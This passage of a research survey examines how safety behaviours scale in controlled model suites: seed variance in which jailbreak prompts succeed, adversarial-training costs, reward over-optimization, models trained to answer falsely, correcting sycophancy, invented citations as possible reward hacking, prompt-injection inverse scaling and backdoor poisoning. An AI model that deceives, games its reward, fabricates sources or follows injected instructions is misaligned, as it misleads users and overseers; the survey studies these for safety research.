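The average correlation was 0.984 between two post-trained copies of the same pretraining run, 0.811 between two pretraining runs on the same recipe, and 0.779 between runs on different recipes. Changing the pretraining run therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

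Much of the 0.811 correlation comes from some prompts being harder for every model to refuse. On a subset of prompts where the researchers could estimate and remove this shared difficulty, the gap between copies of one run and separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

The pattern also held at smaller sizes. These are the results for the study's main recipe:

| Size | Copies of one pretraining run | Different pretraining seeds | Difference |
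|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300M | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1B | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The smaller difference at 1B would fit the finding that larger models converge more, but three runs per size on one recipe are not enough to establish a trend.

The recipe explained 49% of the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run 32% and the post-training seed 19%. The ranking of these three is uncertain because the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. Still, the recipe clearly matters more for how often a model breaks than for which prompts break it.

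An automatic classifier labeled 53% of answers as non-refusals, but human checks found that about 28% were, so the reported average non-refusal rates are too high. The correlations are more reliable, because correcting for the classifier's errors hardly changed them and human labels for four of the models showed the same pattern.

### Training again from the same seed

To test whether the seed itself explains these differences, the researchers trained one of the 1B models twice more from its original seed. Both reruns began with the same weights and data order as the original. After post-training, the three versions had an average correlation of 0.844, which is only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds and far below the 0.985 for copies of one run.

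In a test with three short runs, nearly all the blocks of weights differed between runs after a single training step, by a few parts in a million overall. By step 100, the difference had grown to about 2%. In the first full rerun, the final weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a model with a different seed.

The researchers also trained one model that shared only its initial weights with the original and another that shared only its data order. Neither kind of sharing detectably increased agreement. Pairs that shared one of the two had a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

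The reruns did reproduce the original's average performance. The three released models trained with this recipe had a mean benchmark score of 57.9%, and the reruns scored 58.1% and 57.8%. Their losses were also within the normal range. So using the same seed, code and data produced models of similar overall quality, but they didn't fail on the same prompts as the original.

This evidence comes from one original model, and the reported intervals account only for variation in the choice of prompts. On harmless prompts, the first rerun agreed with the original less than models with different seeds agreed with each other (0.793 against 0.851). This is probably due to chance, so the small advantage of using the same seed on harmful prompts could be too. Either way, other researchers can study the same model only if a suite's developers publish its weights, not just its seeds.

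### A gap between sizes and the spread between runs

Suppose a 300M model fails to refuse on 54% of its attempts and a 1B model on 48%. These numbers are invented, but the DataDecide study gives a realistic estimate of the spread. One model's average rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its recipe's average. If the spread is the same at both sizes, the standard error of the gap is

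√(3.44² + 3.44²) ≈ 4.9 points.

With n pretraining runs per size, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √n:

| Runs per size | Standard error of each average | Standard error of the gap | Approximate 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −3.5 to 15.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 to 9.0 |

With one run per size, the 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. With three runs per size, the range for the gap just excludes zero, but only because the calculation treats the spread between runs as known. Estimating that spread from the same runs would give a wider range.

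Training many sizes partly makes up for training each only once. With the same spread and Pythia's eight original sizes, the slope of a straight line fitted against the logarithm of N would have a standard error of about 1.7 points per tenfold increase in size. A true slope of 5 points would usually be detectable, even though most steps between neighboring models would be too noisy to interpret.

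Repeated runs can also show that a difference between two methods is larger than the variation between seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training five 400M models on each version. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 between seeds, and every model in the better group outscored every model in the other. *ReScraper* repeats runs only at 400M, its smallest size, because pretraining is expensive.

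For models that are too expensive to retrain, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of one run. This takes little compute, but it can't detect that a whole run went badly, because all the checkpoints come from that run. The method should work better for ordinary noise than for outliers such as the two 410M runs.

Researchers also have to measure the spread between seeds separately for each test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary 3B models had average benchmark scores within 0.5 points but differed by 1.6 points on a grammar test. Training first on synthetic text improved the benchmark average by 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed, but its effect on the grammar score ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

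Researchers can compare average rates across model sizes once they know the spread between runs. To draw conclusions about size from individual prompts, they would also have to show that models of different sizes agree less than repeated runs of one size do. If a 7B model fails on a prompt that a 1B model handles, that is very little evidence of an effect of size, because two 1B models trained on the same data often differ in the same way.

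Establishing that baseline takes a lot of compute. Pretraining a 1B model again took about 745 H200 hours, and the DataDecide study cites about 15,000 A100 hours for each run in an earlier set of ten 7B models. Post-training one of the 1B models took only about 30 H200 hours, so researchers can repeat the safety training many times with the compute needed for one new pretraining run. But repeating only the safety training would miss most of the variation in which prompts break a model.

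## Safety and preference training added to controlled base models

Pythia, OPT and Cerebras-GPT consist of base models, but later training largely determines whether a model refuses harmful requests, flatters its users or pursues a reward even when quality suffers. To study how these behaviors depend on size, researchers have to add that training themselves, and they can then test whether larger models respond better to it.

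### Resistance to adversarial inputs

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are harder to mislead with inputs designed to cause errors. They turned Pythia models into classifiers by replacing the output layer, resulting in models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 20,000 examples. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer.

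For each model, they measured the share of correctly classified examples that it got wrong after an automated attack altered the input. Excluding examples the model had already misclassified helps to separate poor robustness from poor ability. This works less well for the helpfulness task, where both the smallest and the largest model scored about 61% and guessing would give about 50%. Many of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which are probably easy to overturn.

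Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably more resistant to them. In film review classification, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter classifier than against one with 124 million parameters, and in the word-length task, size made no clear difference.

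Adversarial training helped at every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same level of robustness. They kept any advantage they had at the start but didn't extend it.

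Comparing the models by round isn't entirely fair, because Howe and colleagues trained the 14M model for 60 rounds, the 1B model for 8 and the 12B model for 5, to keep total compute similar. The training attack grew steadily from 8 search steps to 64 over each model's full run, so by round 5 the 12B model was training against 64-step attacks and the 14M model against attacks of about 13 steps. Some of the larger model's faster progress may come from training on these stronger attacks.

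In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalyzed the released data for classifiers of up to 2.6 billion parameters, following a plan registered in advance. To measure how the compute needed to bring the attack's success below 10% grows with model size N, Canale fitted it with N^α.

| Task | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
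| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

On spam, defending a model 340 times larger took about 33 times as much compute. Pretraining compute in Pythia grows in proportion to model size, so the defense's share of it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The unequal schedules affect this result too. As Canale points out, the small models faced attacks that strengthened more slowly, which plausibly inflated their costs and lowered the estimate of α. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but the estimate of α from those models alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the schedules biased the result.

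### Does extra compute favor the attacker or the defender?

Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's compute with the defender's. At each model size, they calculated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. At a fixed size, extra compute helped attackers more than defenders. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the compute.

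Increasing the model's size shifted the balance toward the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually take less compute than attack if this continues, but they are extrapolating from classifiers to much larger systems. They also compare the compute for training a model once with the compute for attacking a single input, and a real attacker may need only one success.

The defender also has to anticipate the kind of attack. Larger models kept more of their protection against a slightly modified attack, but no size reliably withstood one that differed more. Training against a weak attack helped small models resist a strong one more than it helped large models. In Canale's reanalysis, the strong attack still succeeded more than 10% of the time against every model trained this way.

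### Over-optimization in preference training

In classic preference training, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model is imperfect, pushing its score too high can make the answers worse, a problem called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They found that the shape of the decline changed smoothly with the size of the reward model being optimized.

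Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same problem in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)].

Here y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the other answer, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before preference training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. A smaller β lets the model move further from π₀. This is easiest to see in IPO, a related method that minimizes (βΔ − 1)². Its target is Δ = 1/β, which is 10 if β is 0.1 and 100 if β is 0.01. DPO has no such target, since its loss keeps falling as Δ grows.

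The researchers trained Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method called SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset. They plotted this win rate against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and fitted a curve from the study by Gao and colleagues:

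R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. Summaries improve as the model moves away from its starting point until d reaches this value, then get worse. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the fact that quality rises and then falls.

All three methods produced the hump, but the results differed by model size. The 1B model had low win rates, moved much further from its starting point at the same settings, and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The two larger models did much better, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization. With loose constraints, however, the 6.9B model still over-optimized, usually doing best after a quarter of the data and then getting worse.

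The claim that larger models over-optimize less is based on three sizes and one task, with an AI judge. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar humps with a Gemma 2 model and on another dataset, but neither adds another comparison of sizes. The clearest contrast is between the 1B model and the other two, but Pythia 1B differs from its neighbors in more than size, and excluding it would leave only two sizes. Repeating the experiment with Pythia 1.4B would be a good check.

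The researchers suggest a possible explanation, which is that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features, such as people's tendency to prefer longer answers. They measured how much of the model's implicit reward, the change in an answer's log-probability from preference training, they could predict from the answer's length alone. Length explained more of it for the 1B model than for the larger ones.

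Over-optimization may have a cause largely unrelated to model size. The preference loss depends only on the answers that people compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. A model can reach the lowest loss by splitting its probability between those two answers, or by putting nearly all of it on the third, which nobody rated.

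### Models trained to give false answers

A model may give a false answer while its internal activations still contain the correct one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this situation deliberately by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts sums whose first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned six Pythia sizes from 410M to 12B, plus Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models.

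The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a statement is true. They trained the probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. To score a probe, they used

recovery = (AUC − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's false labels, and the ceiling is the AUC of one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75%. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% recovery corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79.

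These percentages are averages over models and datasets, so they don't show whether probes work better on larger models. A trend in recovery would also need careful interpretation, because small changes in AUC shift recovery a lot when the floor and ceiling are close. On a dataset about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so a change of 0.01 in the AUC moves recovery by 25 percentage points. Small models that know few of the answers could have equally narrow gaps, which would make their recovery scores very noisy. Plotting the AUC, floor and ceiling separately against model size would avoid this problem.

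Mallen and colleagues taught the models to give false answers mostly by training small sets of extra weights, called adapters, while keeping the original network fixed. This may leave the knowledge from pretraining unusually easy to find, since heavier training could change the activations more.

### Correcting sycophancy and false answers

Canale also ran a pilot study of how much training it takes to correct an unwanted behavior in Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The sizes differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so the family isn't a controlled suite, but every size got the same corrective training. The study measured the compute used until the behavior fell to a target rate, provided that accuracy on MMLU stayed within two points of its starting value. If every size needed the same number of examples, compute would grow in proportion to the parameter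 count N (as N¹).

| Behavior | Rate before correction | Target | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | Rises with size, 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 |
| Choosing a false answer | Falls with size, 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 |
| Choosing a risky answer about power, survival or wealth | 37% to 48%, no clear trend | 5% | 0.48 |

Before safety training, models of different sizes gave risky answers at similar rates, but the larger ones needed fewer examples to stop. This result is useful because it separates how common a behavior is from how hard it is to correct. The larger models' advantage shrank at the top of the size range, with an exponent of 0.71 when the fit started at 3B.

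The low exponent for false answers owes a lot to the larger models' better starting point. Canale tried a different target, half of each model's own starting rate, and the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The first figure differs from the table because this test used a simpler stopping rule.)

The sycophancy result is uncertain partly because of chance variation between runs. The first 72B run reached the target only at the largest amount of training, but two more runs needed just 128 to 256 examples. Including them lowered the exponent to 0.83.

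### What OLMo's stage checkpoints add

Testing OLMo's checkpoints from each stage of post-training can show which stage changed a behavior, which isn't possible when comparing only the base model and the finished assistant. In their dialect study, Kou and colleagues scored how much a reply adapts to its user. A score of 100 means that replies to two users differ as much as the users' requests do.

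| OLMo 2 size | British spelling, base | British spelling, after preference training | Informal style, base | Informal style, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16.6 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| 7B | 17.1 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 13B | 17.9 | 4.5 | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| 32B | 19.6 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Post-training made replies more standard at all four sizes, but the effect showed no steady trend with model size. For the 7B model, the British spelling score fell from 17.1 to 12.0 after supervised fine-tuning and to 5.8 after preference training, and reinforcement learning hardly changed it.

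The checkpoints also allow a more sensitive test. For any reply y, researchers can calculate

[log π_after(y) − log π_before(y)] / length of y,

which shows whether a training stage made that reply more or less likely. By this measure, preference training generally favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, even though the finished models answered nearly everyone in standard English. In the raw scores, OLMo 2 32B reversed the pattern. This could have looked like an effect of size, but a later OLMo model with 32 billion parameters showed no reversal, and the one in OLMo 2 disappeared after an adjustment for how likely each reply had been beforehand.

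Researchers can also repeat a single training stage with different data. Kou and colleagues reran preference training from the released OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, adding examples that reward replies in the user's dialect. The model adapted more to dialect features absent from those examples only when the examples made up a third of the data. The gain ranged from 2.3 to 9.0 points across four runs, so one rerun would not estimate it reliably.

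Refusals could be studied in the same way. Lu and colleagues found that preference training for helpfulness eroded a 1B model's refusals, and OLMo 2's checkpoints allow the same before-and-after measurement at four sizes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that the reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2 1B add no safety data, so any change in refusals during those stages would be a side effect of training for something else.

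Comparing checkpoints can show when a problem appears without showing why. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared twelve checkpoints from the post-training of three open models and found that invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources made the problem much worse in post-trained models. These models may have learned to look well sourced because raters reward it, or they may be following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could establish the cause.

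### One recipe for every size

As in pretraining, the same settings can suit one size better than another. These invented refusal rates show what can go wrong:

| Model | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 410M | 60% | 80% |
| 6.9B | 85% | 75% |

At the low learning rate, the larger model refuses 25 points more often, and at the high rate it refuses 5 points less often. With each model at its best rate, the larger one refuses 5 points more often. A study that used only one learning rate would report one of the first two results, with no sign that anything was wrong.

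The number of passes through the data causes a similar problem. If one model peaks after a quarter of a pass and another after a full pass, comparing them at the end of training mixes the effect of size with that of overtraining. Even an adapter of fixed rank isn't equivalent across sizes. In Canale's pilot, the adapter made up 0.3% of the parameters at 72B and nearly 2% at 0.5B.

Tuning each size separately is difficult because training statistics are a poor guide to quality. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's summaries and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking the preference pairs. Researchers therefore have to generate and judge answers at several settings for every size. They could then compare sizes at equal numbers of examples, at equal compute and at equal distance from the starting model, and check whether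 the trend holds in all three comparisons.

Small models may also fail a safety test because they can't do the task. On LogiQA, a four-option reasoning test, Biderman and colleagues report that Pythia models from 70M to 1B score 21% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing. If such a model endorses a false conclusion, that is very weak evidence about its honesty. Ability can also drop during the correction. Canale's smallest Qwen2.5 model met the targets for false and risky answers in only one of six runs, because its MMLU accuracy fell too far in the others.

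Academic post-training is also much lighter than commercial post-training. The 67 runs in Canale's main pilot took 68 GPU-hours in total, and Rafailov and colleagues trained on a single summarization dataset. Commercial developers train their assistants on many tasks, and Howe and colleagues note that they probably add separate filters for inputs and outputs. A small model that over-optimizes on one narrow dataset might do better with more varied data, and a large model that changes its answers after a few examples might lose the correction just as quickly in a later training stage.

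## From the largest suite models to frontier systems

Pythia 12B took about 2.4 × 10²² operations to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, roughly 800 and 19,000 times as much. Both gaps are larger than the range of compute within the original Pythia suite, which spans a factor of at most about 600. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Grok-3 from early 2025, so the gap to the newest systems is probably even larger.

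Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a useful reference because its training compute is public. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Xu, Elmatad and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's training budget as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 1,600 times that of Pythia 12B.

### The largest open models

Fully open models, whose developers publish the data and code as well as the weights, have closed part of this gap. Marin, an open research project, documents one model from its 2026 suite Delphi in *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Delphi has 88 runs, and its largest model has 25 billion parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a larger Marin model that uses only part of its network for each token. Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025, is also among the largest fully open models.

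| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi run, 2026 | 25B | 600B | 1 × 10²³ | 4 |
| Marin's sparse model, 2026 | 129B (16B active) | About 1T | 1 × 10²³ | 4 |
| OLMo 3 32B, 2025 | 32B | Nearly 6T | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Almost 50 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 70B | 15T | About 6 × 10²⁴ | 260 |

The compute figures for OLMo 3 and Apertus, and the token count for Marin's sparse model, come from the 6ND estimate. By that estimate, Apertus's training compute is within a factor of about three of GPT-4's. But Apertus comes in only two sizes, so it provides little evidence about trends. Delphi has many sizes trained with one recipe, but its largest run used only four times as much compute as Pythia 12B.

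Large runs can also have problems that barely appear in smaller ones. Marin trained a 32B model on the recipe it had used for an 8B model and saw many more sudden jumps in the loss. Size can't be the whole explanation, because trial runs at 70B also had fewer jumps than the 32B run. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the jumps stopped after a change partway through the run. The team also had to repeat the final stage of training, because a mathematics dataset was contaminated and the shuffling method had shifted the loss. The finished 32B model therefore differs from the 8B in training history as well as size.

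### Differences other than compute

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. The "size" of such a model can mean either its total or its active parameter count. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) presents a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. That is about 1,300 tokens per active parameter but 43 per total parameter. We can't tell from a trend measured against N in Pythia which parameter count to use for these models.

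Several suites have narrowed individual differences:

| Frontier feature | Closest open or controlled models | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Marin's sparse model | A range of sizes with safety measurements |
| Many tokens per parameter | Small Pythia models; DataDecide, at 100 | The same ratios at large sizes |
| Synthetic and filtered data | DataDecide; Delphi; the 255 models of Held and colleagues | Post-trained versions |
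| Long reinforcement learning | OLMo 3 | More than two sizes |
| Tool use | The poisoned agents of Hu and colleagues | Sizes above 4B and harder tasks |

No suite combines these features across many sizes. Later training is probably the largest omission. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that it can substantially change what a model does without extra pretraining compute.

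### Forecasts of the loss

Dey and colleagues used the Cerebras-GPT models up to 6.7B to forecast the loss of the 13B model. The actual loss was within 0.5% of the forecast, but training the 13B model took less than four times as much compute as training the 6.7B model.

Delphi is a much harder test. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) divides Delphi's 88 runs into 81 small ones for fitting a scaling law and 7 large ones for checking it. Marin published its forecast in advance, extrapolating about 300-fold in compute, and the largest run's loss was within 0.2% of it. For the sparse model, Liang reports a final loss below the published forecast of 2.252, which is a good result for the model but still a forecasting error.

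Forecast accuracy depends heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of Delphi's seven large runs on a varied collection of text. The Delphi team's own forecast had an average error of 0.018, while fitting the standard Chinchilla formula to the 81 small runs gave an error of 0.149, about eight times as large. Xu and colleagues found that the usual way of fitting parabolas to equal-compute runs is biased even on artificial data without noise. For Llama 3, this method gives a model size that is too small, an error they equate to 6.5% of the training budget.

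Extending the Cerebras-GPT law to Grok-3's compute shows how uncertain such long extrapolations are. The law gives a loss of about 1.02, half of which is its poorly estimated constant. Nobody could test the forecast on the same corpus, the Pile, because a run at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 39 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as the Pile contains.

### Choosing data with small models

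Some decisions only require knowing which of two options will be better. In DataDecide, rankings from 150M models were right about 80% of the time and took about 2% of the compute of the 1B runs.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend across several small sizes, but none gave better decisions than ranking recipes at a single size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a fitted trend could predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, while a ranking at one size can't. The measured curves crossed often, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise.

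The compute needed to predict which recipe would do best varied widely between tests. Small models could rank recipes for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were no better than trivial until the 1B target runs were well under way.

When the researchers replaced accuracy with a more sensitive measure, the probability of the correct answer, decisions on two programming tests went from useless to about 80% correct. The change did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics tests. A safety researcher could likewise measure the probability of an unwanted answer in models too small to produce it often, but would have to check that this probability predicts the behavior of larger models.

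### Why test scores are harder to forecast

Loss averages over a huge number of tokens, so it tends to change smoothly even when individual abilities appear abruptly. A test score depends on one ability and often changes little until the model passes a threshold.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, dealt with this by forecasting in two steps. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each size on four amounts of text. First, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the loss on each test's correct answers. Then they converted this loss, L, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

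accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Here L₀ marks the middle of the rise, k sets its direction and steepness, and a and b set its height and starting level. For an invented four-option test with b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 1 and k = −10, equal drops in loss have very unequal effects:

| Loss on the correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25.5% |
| 1.3 | 28.6% |
| 1.1 | 45.2% |
| 0.9 | 79.8% |

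Someone who had only the first two models would see a gain of 3 points and might expect little from the next two.

Bhagia and colleagues used small models to forecast the scores of OLMo 2 7B and 13B before their late training stages. Together, the small models took 1.3% of the 13B model's compute. The forecasts were within 2 points on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, and about 4 points off on average. They were much worse on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, where they underestimated accuracy. The method relied on scoring the full text of each answer, because models can't reliably choose an answer by its letter until they have several billion parameters.

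Studies differ on whether the intermediate step helps. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from N and D, their average error exceeded 30 points. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which tested models of up to 17 billion parameters, finds that a direct law works better than two steps if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. The results are compatible because the studies used different formulas and Bhagia and colleagues varied the number of tokens per parameter, from 20 to 200 in the small models and up to about 580 in the targets.

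Other evidence is less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing results and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off, and some get worse. A neural network trained on the histories of open models to predict these paths cut the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier forecasting methods had not been tested on difficult reasoning in graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

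### Abilities that small models lack

A forecast is hardest when every available model scores close to zero. Delphi models solve almost no GSM8K problems until about 10²² operations, and the 10²³ model solves 25.9%. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, fitted an ordinary law to models with at most 10²⁰ operations, and it missed the largest model's score by 13 points. (The abstract says the forecast was too low, while a figure caption says it was too high.)

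They got a better forecast by giving the small models help. In the most accurate version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word of the answer. The hint level H sets how strong that influence is, and H = 0 is the ordinary test. They then fitted one law to compute and help together:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, F is the floor, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and σ is the S-shaped function from the DPO loss. Since C and H enter the same sum, a given amount of help has the same effect as some amount of extra compute. The small models' scores with help therefore show where on the curve a larger model would be without help. Setting C = 23 and H = 0 gave a forecast within 3 points of the real score.

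This thousandfold extrapolation is about as long as the one from Pythia 12B to GPT-4. But the evidence that it works comes from a single model at 10²³ operations, and the method needs problems with known solutions. van Adrichem and colleagues hope to extend it to dangerous capabilities and long agent tasks. The method would be harder to apply to honesty or willingness to deceive. A prompt that pressures a model to deceive could serve as the hint, but there is no obvious reason why pressure should substitute for extra compute.

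### A trend that reversed

The Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven of them on still larger models, and performance recovered on six. Extrapolating the original downward trends would have missed these recoveries. Adding one worked example to the prompt made every trend either flat or U-shaped, so the original decline depended partly on the prompt.

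Trends can also reverse so that larger models become less safe. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is processing) first improved with size and then got worse. A likely reason is that very small models don't understand the hidden instruction well enough to follow it. Someone who tested only models up to the size where resistance peaked would have concluded that scale makes models safer. These were commercial model families, so factors other than size may have contributed, but the same pattern could occur in a controlled suite.

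### Do mechanisms carry over?

The optimistic view is that small controlled runs reveal how training works, and that the same mechanisms operate in larger models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, defend this view for research on model design. They found regular scaling laws in models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. The law was invisible with 4 settings per model size, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256. Small models needed the search most, because only 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

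Some researchers recommend learning qualitative lessons from small models, because small errors compound when extrapolating the loss. In a test case, they found that placing a model's normalization layers before its main computations works better as models grow. However, their largest model had only 268 million parameters, and they expect research on training data to need different methods. That matters for safety because most experiments on controlled suites change the data.

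Liu and colleagues found evidence of shared mechanisms at larger sizes. Models from 410M to 13B learned to copy text first, then to manipulate words and extract facts, and only later to do multi-step arithmetic. The models' internal activations also carried information about this order. By comparing activations across tasks, Liu and colleagues could predict how a model's accuracy on an unseen combination of skills would develop, and their predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average. This supports the optimistic view for basic skills, but all the models were far below frontier scale.

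The opposing view is that nobody can infer an agent's safety from small base models. Of these researchers, Lourie, Hu and Cho come closest to this view, arguing that forecasters have to learn when scaling laws fail rather than assume they hold. They studied ordinary benchmarks, and the problem is probably worse for agents. An agent's behavior depends on post-training, which most suites lack, and on its tools and its ability to carry out long tasks. Researchers also can't test whether a small model would misuse an ability it doesn't have.

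The poisoning experiments partly support both views. A simple backdoor needed a nearly constant number of documents across model sizes, which suggests a mechanism that could well extend to larger models. But in finished agents, the attack's success rate depended strongly on model size. Even memorization, which rises regularly with size, is hard to forecast for individual texts. Small models are therefore more useful for showing that an attack is possible, or for learning what makes it stronger, than for estimating how often it would succeed against a frontier agent.
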